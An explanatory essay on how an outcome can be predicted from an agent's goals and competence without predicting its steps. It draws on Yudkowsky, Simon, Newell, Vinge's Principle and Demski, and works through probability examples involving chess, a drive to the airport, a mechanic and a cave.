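# Predicting Outcomes from Goals without a Model of the Process

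## The question: knowing the end without knowing the steps

People often predict an outcome from what someone is trying to achieve. They expect a removal firm to have the furniture in the new house by evening without knowing which box will go into the van first, and they expect a strong chess player to beat a weak one without knowing which pawn will move on the tenth turn. These predictions rest on knowing the goal and on confidence in whoever pursues it. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and control engineers have each studied part of this inference, often under other names and for other purposes.

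Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, states the puzzle plainly in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using a chess game and a drive to the airport as examples.

In the chess game, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays far too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he can find, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. He says that his belief that Kasparov is the better player concerns the final position. Finished games fall into wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G (a resignation counts as a move into a lost position), and to think Kasparov better is to put more probability on "Kasparov wins". That class contains so many positions that someone who predicts it has predicted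 almost nothing about where the pieces will stand. Still, an enormous number of other positions would prove the prediction wrong, a risk that a forecaster who spreads his probability evenly over everything does not take.

If Kasparov loses a game, that refutes the claim that he would win it but only weakens the claim that he is the better player. Suppose, with made-up figures, that someone who thinks Kasparov is better gives him a 60% chance of a win, 35% of a draw and 5% of a loss, while someone who thinks the players are equal gives him 25%, 50% and 25%. A loss then multiplies the odds that the players are equal, rather than Kasparov being better, by 5. A draw multiplies those odds by about 1.4, and a win divides them by 2.4.

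Yudkowsky imagines visiting an unfamiliar city, where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. At each intersection he cannot tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he predicts that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and had to take entirely different streets. His flight leaves soon, so he would not get into the car unless he expected to arrive. The prediction is wrong if the car ends up anywhere else or reaches the airport too late for his flight. No single turn would prove it wrong, though a long stretch in the wrong direction might make a passenger uneasy.

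### Three ways to predict

Yudkowsky describes ordinary prediction as using a forward model, which computes each next state of a process from the present one. To predict where the planets will be next year, for example, we take the positions and speeds of all the major bodies, work out how they pull on one another, move everything forward by a small step, and repeat. Easier problems have a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer directly. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it shows heads after an even number of turns and tails after an odd number. This tells us it will show heads after 100 minutes and tails after 37, without working through each turn.

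The passenger can predict the destination from the friend's goal, but not where the car will be 37 minutes into the drive. The passenger also doesn't need to know where in the city the trip begins, whereas an astronomer can't make a prediction without the starting positions.

In the comments under *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader named Richard objected that astronomers do not step the Solar System forward. He said they fit the parameters of the exact solution for one body and the Sun, then add corrections for the pull of the other bodies. Even if he is right about current practice, the contrast with the passenger still holds, because either method gives the position of Mars on any date, including all the dates in between, while the passenger cannot predict the intermediate steps of the trip.

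The passenger has a different kind of information. Yudkowsky lists it: the friend wants the passenger to make the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows enough about the city. The last item is a relation between the friend and the city, and the passenger can be sure of it without knowing any street names.

### Goals, preferences and competence

A *success criterion* specifies which outcomes count as success for an agent, or ranks outcomes, without specifying how the agent reaches them. The friend's criterion is that the passenger is at the airport in time for the flight. A *goal attribution* is a claim that a system pursues a given success criterion, made to predict or explain what the system brings about.

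The yes-or-no kind of criterion is standard in AI planning, which builds programs that work out sequences of actions. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) describe a goal of this kind as dividing the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not, which they thought far too crude for choosing actions. If four routes all reach the airport in time, all four pass the test and it gives no reason to take one over another. If no route does, it gives no guidance. The passenger has the same problem when he predicts his friend's choice. His criterion admits every route that gets there, so he cannot use it to predict which one the friend will take.

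A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Wellman and Doyle require that it cover every pair of outcomes and be transitive. Transitivity means, for example, that if arriving an hour early is at least as good as arriving with ten minutes to spare, which is at least as good as missing the flight, then arriving an hour early is at least as good as missing the flight. In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski (2023) suggests reading the airport case with such a ranking, based on how fast the two arrive.

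The yes-or-no test summarizes a full ranking of outcomes, and it can mislead. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a monkey that wants bananas. Some outcomes in which it has them (it slipped on a peel, it took all day) are worse for it than some in which it does not. They therefore call something a goal only with all else equal: an outcome with the bananas must be at least as good as an otherwise identical outcome without them. A forecaster who forgets this condition will make wrong predictions. The friend may dearly want the passenger to catch the flight and still stop for an injured cyclist. Wellman and Doyle also point out that winning a chess game only approximates what a player wants. If Kasparov needs just a draw to win a match, he may play for a draw, and the prediction "Kasparov wins" then fails for that game even though he gets what he wants.

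A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. In the tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern, the preferences come first and theorists construct the numbers to reflect them. Sometimes only the order of the numbers matters and sometimes their size does too; Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, call these ordinal and cardinal preferences. Size matters once there is risk. Suppose the motorway gets the car there early nine times in ten, and the tenth time a jam makes the passenger miss his flight, while the back roads always get him there with minutes to spare. Put an early arrival at 1 and a missed flight at 0. The motorway is then worth

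0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

on average. A friend who values a tight arrival at 0.95 takes the back roads, and one who values it at 0.8 takes the motorway, though both rank the three outcomes alike. Without those numbers the passenger cannot foresee the choice. He can put his chance of arriving in time at 90% or better without them.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation it can meet. *Goal-Directedness*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, writes it as a function π: S → A from states to actions. The friend's policy would list which turn he takes at every intersection, at every hour and in all traffic conditions. Someone with that list, a map and a traffic report could predict the drive step by step, as one can predict the motion of the planets. The *mechanism* is the parts of a system and the way they produce its behaviour. Here the parts are the friend's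 eyes, memory and hands, and the car he drives.

*Competence* is the ability to meet a success criterion in a given range of situations, including the knowledge this takes. Knowing that someone is competent is different from knowing their criterion. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that two minds that are both extremely good at steering will often steer to different destinations. For example, a taxi driver who is as skilled as the friend but has a different passenger ends up across town.

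### A test on outcomes, or a state inside the agent

The definition of a success criterion doesn't require the agent to hold the goal in mind. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) describes two ways to program a software agent. The programmer can give the agent only a stock of plans that bring about the right result, in which case the goal is just the programmer's specification of the behaviour and nothing in the agent represents it. Or the programmer can store the goal in the agent, which uses it to generate plans and can make a new plan when the old one fails. The paper's own definition of a goal is stricter than a test on outcomes, since it requires a mental attitude and a choice to put effort into bringing something about. Agents that merely learn a policy can fall short of that definition and still repeatedly drive their surroundings towards the same state.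 LessWrong describes this behaviour in simple reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn by trial and reward.

A passenger can easily miss the difference between the friend, who knows where he is going, and a hired driver who follows a printed list of forty turns to the terminal without knowing where it ends. On an ordinary day, the passenger can be equally sure of arriving with either driver. But if the police close a bridge, the friend finds another route, while the hired driver is stuck at the barrier. Both drivers had passed the same test of outcomes on earlier trips, so no one could tell from their records which of them would cope with a closed bridge.

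### Ends to reach and conditions to maintain

Many goals have no end in time. Poole and Mackworth separate achievement goals, which must hold in the final state, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state the agent passes through. Reaching the airport is an achievement goal, and avoiding collisions on the way is a maintenance goal. *Initial States and Goals*, in the second edition of their textbook, also lists transient goals, which the agent must meet at some point along the way, such as collecting a forgotten passport, and resource goals, such as burning as little fuel as possible. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use temporal logic notation, in which ◇φ means that φ holds eventually and □φ means that it always holds.

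Richard's main example in the comments under *Belief in Intelligence* is a thermostat, which has a maintenance goal. He sets it to 20°C and can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but he cannot predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people come in. Strictly, □(20 degrees), meaning that the room is always at 20°C, is false as soon as somebody opens a window. The formula □(¬φ → ◇φ), which van Riemsdijk and colleagues give for an agent that corrects problems only after they occur, fits better because it means that whenever the temperature is off, it eventually comes back.

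In the thermostat example, the outcome and the steps happen at the same time. We can predict the temperature at three o'clock and at four, but not the switching at either time. So "knowing the end" means knowing what the criterion tests, whenever it occurs.

Richard's larger objection was that what Yudkowsky described isn't strange. Every control system adjusts its actions to the circumstances so that the result stays the same. He is right that the pattern is ordinary. But he also grants that we know exactly how a thermostat chooses its actions, nearly enough about driving to reproduce it, and almost nothing about how Kasparov wins. An engineer can predict the room's temperature from the thermostat's wiring diagram, but nobody has such a diagram for Kasparov, so the prediction that he will win needs some other support.

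### What "without any model" can mean

Predicting an outcome "without any model of the process" might mean that the forecaster has no forecast of the steps, no account of the mechanism, or no information about the process at all.

Knowing what steps a process will take is independent of knowing how it works. Someone who understands every part of a thermostat still cannot say when it will switch on next Tuesday without a weather forecast. Someone who shares a ride to work with a colleague can predict each turn without knowing how brains store routes, because the colleague takes the same road every day. Yudkowsky claims to need neither kind of knowledge. He cannot foresee the friend's turns or Kasparov's moves, and he does not know how either man chooses them.

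Yudkowsky's confidence depends on every piece of information on his list. If the friend secretly hopes the passenger will stay another week, is hopeless at planning, or moved to the city yesterday, the passenger would be wise to call a taxi, even though the streets are the same. Yudkowsky also assumes some things he does not list, such as a working car and enough time.

One commenter under *Meaning and Agency* holds that he can predict that a process will move things up some ranking without having any beliefs about how it works on the inside. He counts the erosion of mountains as an example. That prediction is still a belief about the process, and he likens it to any good abstraction, a compact model that gives the outcome without the steps. On that description, a goal attribution is also a model, though one with very little detail, and the passenger lacks only a forward model.

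It is less clear how much these forecasts depend on knowing the goal. In the comments under *Belief in Intelligence*, Richard supports the forecast about Kasparov with his record, arguing that he has beaten ordinary masters before, so he can do it, so he will. The step from "can" to "will" needs the goal, since a player who can win may have taken money to lose. A sceptic might answer that the record is enough. Someone who had no notion of winning, and knew only that Kasparov's games tend to end with the other side's king in checkmate, would make the same forecast. This answer is harder to apply to the drive, because the passenger may never have ridden with this friend and so have no record to use. The sceptic can still point to the record of friends who offer lifts, which is good. If the goal adds something to all these frequencies, the two should give different forecasts in some cases.

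That question raises others. One is how to get a probability from what someone wants, plans and knows. The passenger is surer of reaching the airport than of the next turn, even though the turns are what get him there. This is called Vingean uncertainty. A pinball also reaches the bottom of the table by a path nobody can calculate, but it has no goal. If knowing the friend's goal helps the passenger predict the outcome more than knowing about gravity helps the pinball player, how much more does it help, and against what baseline? The friend announced his destination, but most agents don't, so an observer has to infer their goals from their actions. People also dispute whether "because he wanted to" explains the arrival or only predicts it, as part of the debate over what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. The case of the hired driver at the bridge also remains open. A passenger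 who had reached his destination with that driver a hundred times would still have to decide what he could conclude about the driver from those trips, and whether to trust him in another city.

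## How a success criterion yields a prediction

Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, gives an everyday example of a forecast from what someone knows: "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars." Allen Newell was a computer scientist, and the paper was his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The speaker in his example mentions only the mechanic's knowledge, but it takes more than that to get a working car. For an agent and a success criterion S, the full inference is:

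- The agent pursues S.
- Something the agent could do from here would bring S about.
- The agent is competent to find it and do it.
- Nothing stronger opposes the agent.
- Therefore the outcome will satisfy S.

Suppose S is that the car runs again. A forecast that the mechanic will achieve S can fail for several reasons. A mechanic who knows all about cars may not try to repair it because he would rather sell the owner a new one. The engine block may have cracked, and no mechanic can fix the car if the maker stopped supplying blocks years ago. A mechanic with thirty years' experience of petrol engines may not know how to repair an electric car. Or the finance company may tow the car away while the mechanic is waiting for parts, because the owner has fallen behind on his loan. The remedies differ, since a larger fee might persuade the first mechanic to try but would not help if the engine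 block can't be replaced.

If the mechanic is competent to fix this particular car, the car must be fixable, so the second premise is strictly redundant. It is still worth stating because people judge a mechanic by his past jobs, and this job may be impossible. All the premises also have to stay true until the job is finished, and a mechanic who wants to fix the car now may lose interest before then.

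### From premises to a probability

A forecaster is seldom certain of any of this. He can put his doubts into one formula:

P(S) = P(pursues S) × P(achieves S if pursued) + P(does not pursue S) × P(S anyway)

The last term is there because the car might recover without any help, for example if damp had stopped the engine and it dries out overnight. Suppose the owner is 95% sure that the mechanic wants to fix the car, gives him a 98% chance if he tries, and puts the chance of a recovery without him at 1%. Then

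P(S) = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.9315

or about 93%. The 0.98 combines the other three premises. The owner might think it 99.5% likely that the car is fixable, 99% likely that the mechanic can do it if it is, and 99.5% likely that nobody stops him if he can. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.98.

Changing the inputs gives:

| Pursues S | Achieves S if pursued | S anyway | P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
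| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Doubts about the mechanic's motives and doubts about his skill lower the forecast by nearly the same amount. An owner with a forecast of 0.69 or 0.67 still needs to know which doubt produced it, because he can offer a reluctant mechanic a bonus, while an unskilled one needs a manual or a colleague. The chance of S when the mechanic isn't trying has little effect on the forecast if he probably is trying, since it applies to only 5% of cases, but it has a large effect if the owner thinks he probably isn't.

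### What the forecast leaves open

"The car will run again" is true whether the repair is a new alternator, a used one or a cleaned connection, and whether it happens next week or next month. If the owner needs the car by Friday for under £300, he has to add the date and the price to S and estimate the probability again. The new probability cannot be higher, because every outcome in which the car runs by Friday for under £300 is also one in which the car runs.

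Richard, who raised the thermostat in the comments under *Belief in Intelligence*, gives another example. Several readers of a blog had announced that they would come to a meeting on the Saturday. He predicted that the meeting had taken place and that most of them had been there, though he didn't know where they had started or how they had travelled. If there were ten of them, each independently having the 93% chance from the mechanic example, the probability that at least six came is above 99.9%, while the probability that all ten came is only about 49%, so "most" was a much safer prediction than "all". The independence is doubtful, though, since a snowstorm would have kept many of them at home.

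If the success criterion is a ranking of outcomes rather than a yes-or-no test, the prediction is a probability distribution over the ranked outcomes. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that the more intelligent he believes an agent to be, the more probability he puts on outcomes high in its preference ordering.

Sometimes the class of successful outcomes has a single member. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, discusses a puzzle in which the solver must replace each letter with a different digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters, and only one works:

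526485 + 197485 = 723970

Someone who has solved the puzzle himself can therefore predict every digit of a competent solver's answer, but not the order in which the solver will find the digits. A solver who tries digits systematically from the right-hand column has 68 branches to search. One who starts with the most informative columns soon notices that O + E ends in O, so E is 0 or 9, and he needs almost no trial and error.

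### Simon: goals and surroundings

Simon explains why such forecasts work for anything that has adapted to its surroundings, whether by design or by evolution. He distinguishes a thing's inner environment, meaning what it is made of and how its parts fit together, from the outer environment in which it operates. How well the thing serves its purpose depends on both, so a sundial is useful in Phoenix, less useful in Boston, and useless in the Arctic winter. When the inner environment suits the outer one, we can often predict what the thing will do from its purpose and outer environment alone. For example, someone looking at a snowy landscape can guess that most of the animals there are white, knowing little about their biology except that they are often hostile to one another, hunt or flee by sight, and have adapted.

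Economists use the same method to predict how a firm will change its price when the government taxes its product. Suppose a firm sells 100 − p units at a price of p pounds and spends 20 pounds making each one. Its profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is largest at a price of 60. A tax of 10 pounds a unit changes the profit to (p − 30)(100 − p), which is largest at 65, so the economist predicts that the price will rise by 5 pounds. The economist doesn't need to know whether the owner found the old price with calculus or by trial and error.

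Simon thinks this picture is far too simple for real firms. They can usually only guess how sales will respond to the price, so they settle for a result that is good enough, which he calls satisficing. If the firm in the example is content with any profit above 1,100 pounds, it will leave its price at 60 after the tax, because it still earns 1,200. Simon reports that Milton Friedman and many other economists have argued that the gap between a satisfactory result and the best one matters little. The gap in profit is small here, since the best price would earn 1,225 pounds, about 2% more. But the economist who assumed that the firm maximizes profit wrongly predicted a price rise.

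The inner environment "shows through", in Simon's phrase, when the task exceeds what the system can do. A bridge in normal use is a level surface to drive on, and only an overload reveals the strength of its materials. An electric motor reverses as the machine it drives requires, unless the required reversal is faster than the motor can manage. Its behaviour then depends on electromagnetic and mechanical limits that the forecaster could otherwise ignore.

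Simon's best-known example is an ant crossing a beach. Its path is crooked because it goes around pebbles and climbs small dunes at an angle, and he thinks another small creature with its home in the same place might take a very similar path. Someone who knows where the nest is can predict where the path will end and, with a good map of the beach, some of the bends. But the ant deals with each obstacle only when it gets there, so it can easily get stuck in a long detour. Predicting what it will do then requires knowing something about the ant. *Models of Environment* (2016), a chapter on Simon's models of thinking, argues that such inner constraints matter because they stay the same across environments. If so, a forecaster who learns how the ant handles obstacles on the beach can use that knowledge to predict its behavior elsewhere, such as in a garden.

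Some outcomes take very little intelligence to produce. Simon describes market experiments in which simple simulated traders replaced shrewd ones. Each seller had only a minimum price to accept, and each buyer only a maximum price to pay. These markets moved towards a balance of supply and demand almost as fast as markets of rational traders. An economist who predicts the balance because traders are clever gets the right answer, but the balance depends little on their cleverness. Here S is likely to happen anyway, and learning more about the traders barely changes the forecast.

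### Newell: goals and knowledge

The economist in the tax example assumes that the firm knows its own costs and sales. Newell makes the agent's knowledge a separate part of the prediction. Computer scientists already described a computer at several levels, such as its circuits and its programs. Newell proposes another level above the program, the knowledge level, where a system consists only of goals, knowledge and a body to act with. Behaviour at this level follows one law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Someone who knows an agent's goals, knowledge and possible actions can therefore often predict what it will do without modelling its internal processing.

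Newell thinks this is practical because most of what the agent knows is about its surroundings, which the observer can examine too. Goals are internal, but they are fairly stable, and human adults can often say what theirs are. The observer puts himself in the agent's place and asks what he would do with those goals. Predicting actions this way requires more of the observer than predicting the outcome, which is why Yudkowsky could predict that Kasparov would win but couldn't predict his moves.

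The agent's beliefs affect the prediction most when they are wrong. Suppose the alternator has failed, but the mechanic believes the battery is dead. The principle predicts that he will fit a new battery, and an observer who knows about the alternator can predict that the car will soon stop again. An observer who considered only the mechanic's goal and the actual fault would wrongly expect him to replace the alternator.

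A mechanic who has found the fault may still have several ways to fix it. He could fit a new alternator, fit a used one or rebuild the old one, and Newell's principle selects all three. When there are further goals, Newell's rule is to keep only the actions that serve all of them. If the owner needs the car today, rebuilding is too slow, and if the owner also won't pay for a new part, only the used one remains. Sometimes no action serves every goal, and Newell holds that no further principle could settle every such case.

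Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman whom he will marry. The princess knows which is which. She nods towards one of the doors, her lover opens it without hesitation, and the story ends. She loves him and can't bear to see him marry her rival. Newell says that we could not work out which door she chose even from a complete account of her knowledge. Her lover also had to predict her choice. He is right that she knows which door would save his life, but he has to guess which outcome she prefers.

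We learn about the inner properties of Simon's bridge when the load is too heavy. The princess only has to nod, which anyone can do, and yet her goals and knowledge don't determine what she will do. Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete because it may not cover whole ranges of behaviour, which can be explained only by describing how the agent processes information. The knowledge level is a good guide to whether someone can find his own bedroom or add up a column of figures, but a poor one to whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up. In practice, Newell says, people add a few rough ideas about mental processing, allowing for forgetting, stress and conclusions that nobody has had time to think through. He finds these mixtures untidy but often better than a forecast from goals and knowledge alone.

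Such forecasts are hard to test because Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour. An observer who ascribes knowledge after seeing the behaviour can therefore make the principle fit almost anything. If the mechanic replaces a working part, the observer can say that he believed it was broken. The forecast can be proved wrong only if the observer states beforehand what the mechanic wants and knows.

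### What a goal adds to past results

A forecaster can also leave goals out and rely on results. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, works this way. If a player's rating is d points above his opponent's, his expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. That is not the same as a 76% chance of winning. A player who wins 60% of his games, draws 32% and loses 8% also scores 0.76 on average. With equal ratings the formula gives 0.5, and with a lead of 400 points it gives about 0.91.

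The ratings come from earlier games. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, for example 20, times the difference between his actual and expected scores. The favourite with the 200-point lead gains about 5 points if he wins and drops about 15 if he loses. The calculation doesn't use the moves, or even the fact that the game is chess.

This is the sceptic's case for relying on Kasparov's record, expressed in numbers. For another ordinary game between the same two players, knowing that both want to win adds little to the ratings. It adds more when the conditions change, for example if the favourite agrees to start without one of his knights. The formula still gives 0.76, because it doesn't account for missing pieces. Someone who knows that he wants to win expects him to keep playing for checkmate and to plan around the missing knight, with a lower chance of success.

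In losing chess, a variant of chess, a player wins by getting rid of all his pieces. If a strong chess player is trying to win at it, he should be glad to give away his queen, even if he has always protected it in ordinary games. He may still play badly, since skill at ordinary chess may not carry over.

The same difference appears when there is an obstacle. A garage's records might show that its alternators have always come from one supplier. If that supplier closes, you can't predict from that pattern where the next alternator will come from. But an owner who knows that the mechanic wants to finish the job expects him to ring another supplier.

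Even if these predictions are induction over a wider range of cases, as a sceptic could argue, they still use the goal to select the relevant cases. The sceptic could collect games in which one side started without a knight, or drives to the airport from every part of the city, but he has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. Two drives to the airport from opposite ends of the city may not share a single turn. He doesn't yet know where the present drive will end, so he can't match it to past drives by destination reached, but he can match it by where the driver was trying to go.

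The two kinds of evidence work best together, since past results can supply the chance of success if the agent tries, and knowledge of the goal helps to judge whether he is trying. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the favourite has taken money to lose, in which case he will score nothing. The formula for P(S) works for expected scores too, and gives

0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.722

The ratings alone would still give 0.76, and they would fall only after he had started losing.

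## Why the outcome can be more certain than the actions

A weak chess player facing Kasparov is more certain that he will lose than he is of any move Kasparov will use to beat him. This is partly because many different games end in a win for Kasparov, just as it is easier to predict roughly how many heads a thousand coin tosses will give than their exact order. But many possible games also end in a loss for Kasparov, and the weak player gives those almost no probability. He must therefore believe something about Kasparov's moves taken together, even though he can't predict them individually.

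### Vinge's Principle

If the weak player could predict Kasparov's move in every position, he could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves himself. He can't play that well, so he can't predict them all. This is Vinge's Principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI and mathematics, opens with Vinge's recollection of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

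According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach, and only to prediction without a machine's help. A reader of the page objected that someone could predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, by working through its program with pencil and paper, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle is therefore about what a forecaster can work out before the move is made, and it doesn't apply to someone with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer.

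Yudkowsky points out that predicting a player's exact moves takes more than equal skill, because the forecaster must also foresee the player's mistakes. Someone as strong as Kasparov might see the best move in a position where Kasparov misses it, and so predict the wrong move. But even a weak player can guess that Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that he won't allow checkmate on the next move.

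Deep Blue's programmers, like the passenger on the way to the airport, were surer of the result than of the actions, a state called *Vingean uncertainty*. Deep Blue played chess better than they did, so they could not foresee its moves, but they knew it chose moves by how likely they were to lead to a win.

### A random copy of an expert

In October 2008 Yudkowsky described a thought experiment that separates uncertainty about the moves from uncertainty about the result. Someone shows him chess positions, and he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make. Although he is a weak player, his probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that Kasparov plays the moves rated 10% likely about one time in ten. At worst, if there are 37 legal moves, he can give each a probability of 1/37. He can do a little better by giving lower probabilities to moves that look suicidal.

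A computer then plays chess by drawing its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. In any given position, Yudkowsky makes the same forecast for the computer's next move as for Kasparov's. Yet he expects to beat the computer easily, and he expects Kasparov to crush him. He thinks the computer will play even worse than he does, because he always plays the move he considers best, while the computer plays it only as often as he thinks Kasparov would. Suppose he gives a total of 5% in each position to moves that look dreadful to him. The chance that the computer plays at least one of them in 40 moves is

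1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

Kasparov may play just as many moves that look dreadful to Yudkowsky, but he will have a reason for them.

Arbital's version replaces Kasparov with Deep Blue and calls the random copy RandomBlue. The copy is weak only because the observer knows little about chess. If Kasparov wrote down the probabilities, he would put nearly all the probability on strong moves, and a computer that chose moves at random using those probabilities would be a formidable opponent.

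### Why a surprising move is good news for one and bad news for the other

When Deep Blue makes a move that looks unlikely, it must have rated that move above every alternative, including the one the observer expected. The most likely reason, according to Arbital, is that the move is better than the observer realized. When RandomBlue makes the same move, its random number generator has probably landed on a bad one.

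Suppose the observer sees two plausible moves. A quiet one would give Deep Blue a 70% chance of winning. The other gives away its queen. He thinks there is a 10% chance that this is a brilliant sacrifice, which would win 95% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is a blunder, after which Deep Blue would still win 20% of the time. If Deep Blue's search can tell which it is, Deep Blue will give up the queen only when the sacrifice is brilliant, so the observer puts 10% on that move. RandomBlue gives up the queen 10% of the time too, whether or not it is a good idea. To compare this one move on its own, let Deep Blue play the rest of the game in both cases. The observer's estimates of the chance of winning are then:

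| Who makes the move | Before the move | After the quiet move | After the queen sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 72.5% | 70% | 95% |
| RandomBlue | 65.75% | 70% | 27.5% |

The 27.5% is the observer's original estimate for the sacrifice, 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.20. RandomBlue's choice gives him no reason to change it.

The sacrifice doesn't help him work out which of the two he is watching, since both make it equally often. If he isn't sure, he has to average the two rows. With these numbers, the sacrifice raises his estimate only if he was already more than about 63% sure he was watching Deep Blue. Likewise, a passenger who trusts his friend can assume an odd turn is a clever shortcut, while one who already had doubts will start to worry.

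### Ten choices in a cave

Chess has too many possible games to list, so a smaller example is easier to check. A visitor to a cave must pass through ten chambers to reach the surface. Each chamber has four exits. One leads on, the other three are dead ends, and there isn't enough lamp oil to turn back. A guide who knows the cave leads one party, and a man who picks each exit at random leads another. The visitor can't tell the exits apart, so in each chamber he gives every exit a 25% chance of being chosen, whichever leader he is predicting.

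There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible routes of ten exits, and the visitor considers them all equally likely under either leader. But the guide's party is certain to get out, while the other leader's party has one chance in 1,048,576 of doing so.

The difference is that only the guide's choices are correlated with the cave. For any one exit, the probability that it is the right one and that the guide chooses it is 1/4. For the other man, it is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Over all four exits, the guide has a 100% chance of choosing correctly and the other man has a 25% chance. The visitor knows that the guide will choose the right exits, although he doesn't know which exits those are.

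Now suppose the visitor learns the right exit in some of the chambers, and the man who draws lots uses the visitor's new probabilities for the guide.

| Right exits the visitor knows | Chance that he predicts the guide's whole route | Chance that the random copy gets out | Chance that the guide gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 100% |
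| 9 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A visitor who could predict the guide's whole route would know the way out and could lead the party himself, as Vinge's Principle implies.

The guide has to be very reliable for this to work. If he is right 95% of the time in each chamber, his party gets out only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If he is right 99% of the time, it gets out about 90% of the time. With more lamp oil, he could turn back from a dead end and try again. His party would then almost certainly get out, but its route would be even harder to predict because it would include the detours. With enough oil, the man who draws lots would get out too, and the guide's knowledge would only save time.

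### Is a failure of logic necessary?

Yudkowsky and Arbital both attribute the different forecasts for an expert and a random copy to the observer's lack of logical omniscience: he doesn't know everything that follows from what he knows. Arbital goes as far as to say that they are possible only for this reason. For chess, that is right. The moves of a complete game determine its result, and the probability of a complete game is a product:

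P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

Here m₁ is the first move, m₂ the second, and so on. If an observer gives Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probability for each move, whatever moves came before it, he must give them the same probability for every complete game against the same opponent. He must then also give them the same chance of winning, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the games they win. People who expect different results are violating the laws of probability, but this is hard to avoid because no one could add up so many games. With unlimited time to calculate, the observer would discover which moves are strong and revise his forecasts for Deep Blue. A copy that chose its moves at random according to the new forecasts would do as well as he expected Deep Blue to do.

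The argument fails in the cave, because a leader's choice of exits doesn't settle whether his party gets out. That also depends on where the tunnels go, which the visitor can't deduce from anything he knows. His beliefs are consistent even though he gives the two leaders the same probability for every route and very different chances of success. The drive to the airport is similar, since even a passenger with unlimited powers of reasoning wouldn't know the streets of a city he had never seen. So Arbital's claim holds for chess, where the rules fix the answer, but ordinary ignorance of the map is enough to make the passenger less certain of the route than of reaching the airport.

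Many theories of rational choice don't allow for either kind of ignorance. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the traditional agent as one that can model its environment in every detail. Such an agent would already know the way out of the cave. In the post *Vingean Agency*, Demski notes that the theorems that represent an agent's choices by probabilities and utilities assume we can predict all of its decisions, even in situations it will never face. This assumption excludes agents that we understand only through their goals.

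### Demski's definition of endorsement

The visitor would take whichever exit he learned that the guide had taken. Demski builds a definition of agency on this attitude in *Meaning and Agency*. He calls it endorsement, and its simplest form concerns beliefs. If P₁ gives Alice's probabilities and P₂ gives Bob's, then Alice belief-endorses Bob about X when, for any p,

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

In words, if Alice supposes that Bob's probability for X is p, then hers is p too. Demski's example is a coin that only Bob has looked at. Alice still assigns 50% to each side, but if she knew which side Bob was nearly certain of, she would be nearly certain of it too. The quotation marks show that Bob's belief is a fact about the world that Alice can be unsure of.

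Choices need a separate definition because they can't always be averaged. If the options are doors 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2 could mean that door 2 is best or that Alice has no idea. Demski therefore writes C₁ for the way Alice chooses and C₂ for Bob's choice. Alice selection-endorses Bob as pursuing an objective U when, for any option a,

C₁(U | "C₂ = a") = a

So if she were pursuing U and learned that Bob had chosen a, she would choose a too. She can agree that a is a good choice for achieving U without sharing that objective, just as someone losing to Kasparov can agree that Kasparov's moves are good ways to win.

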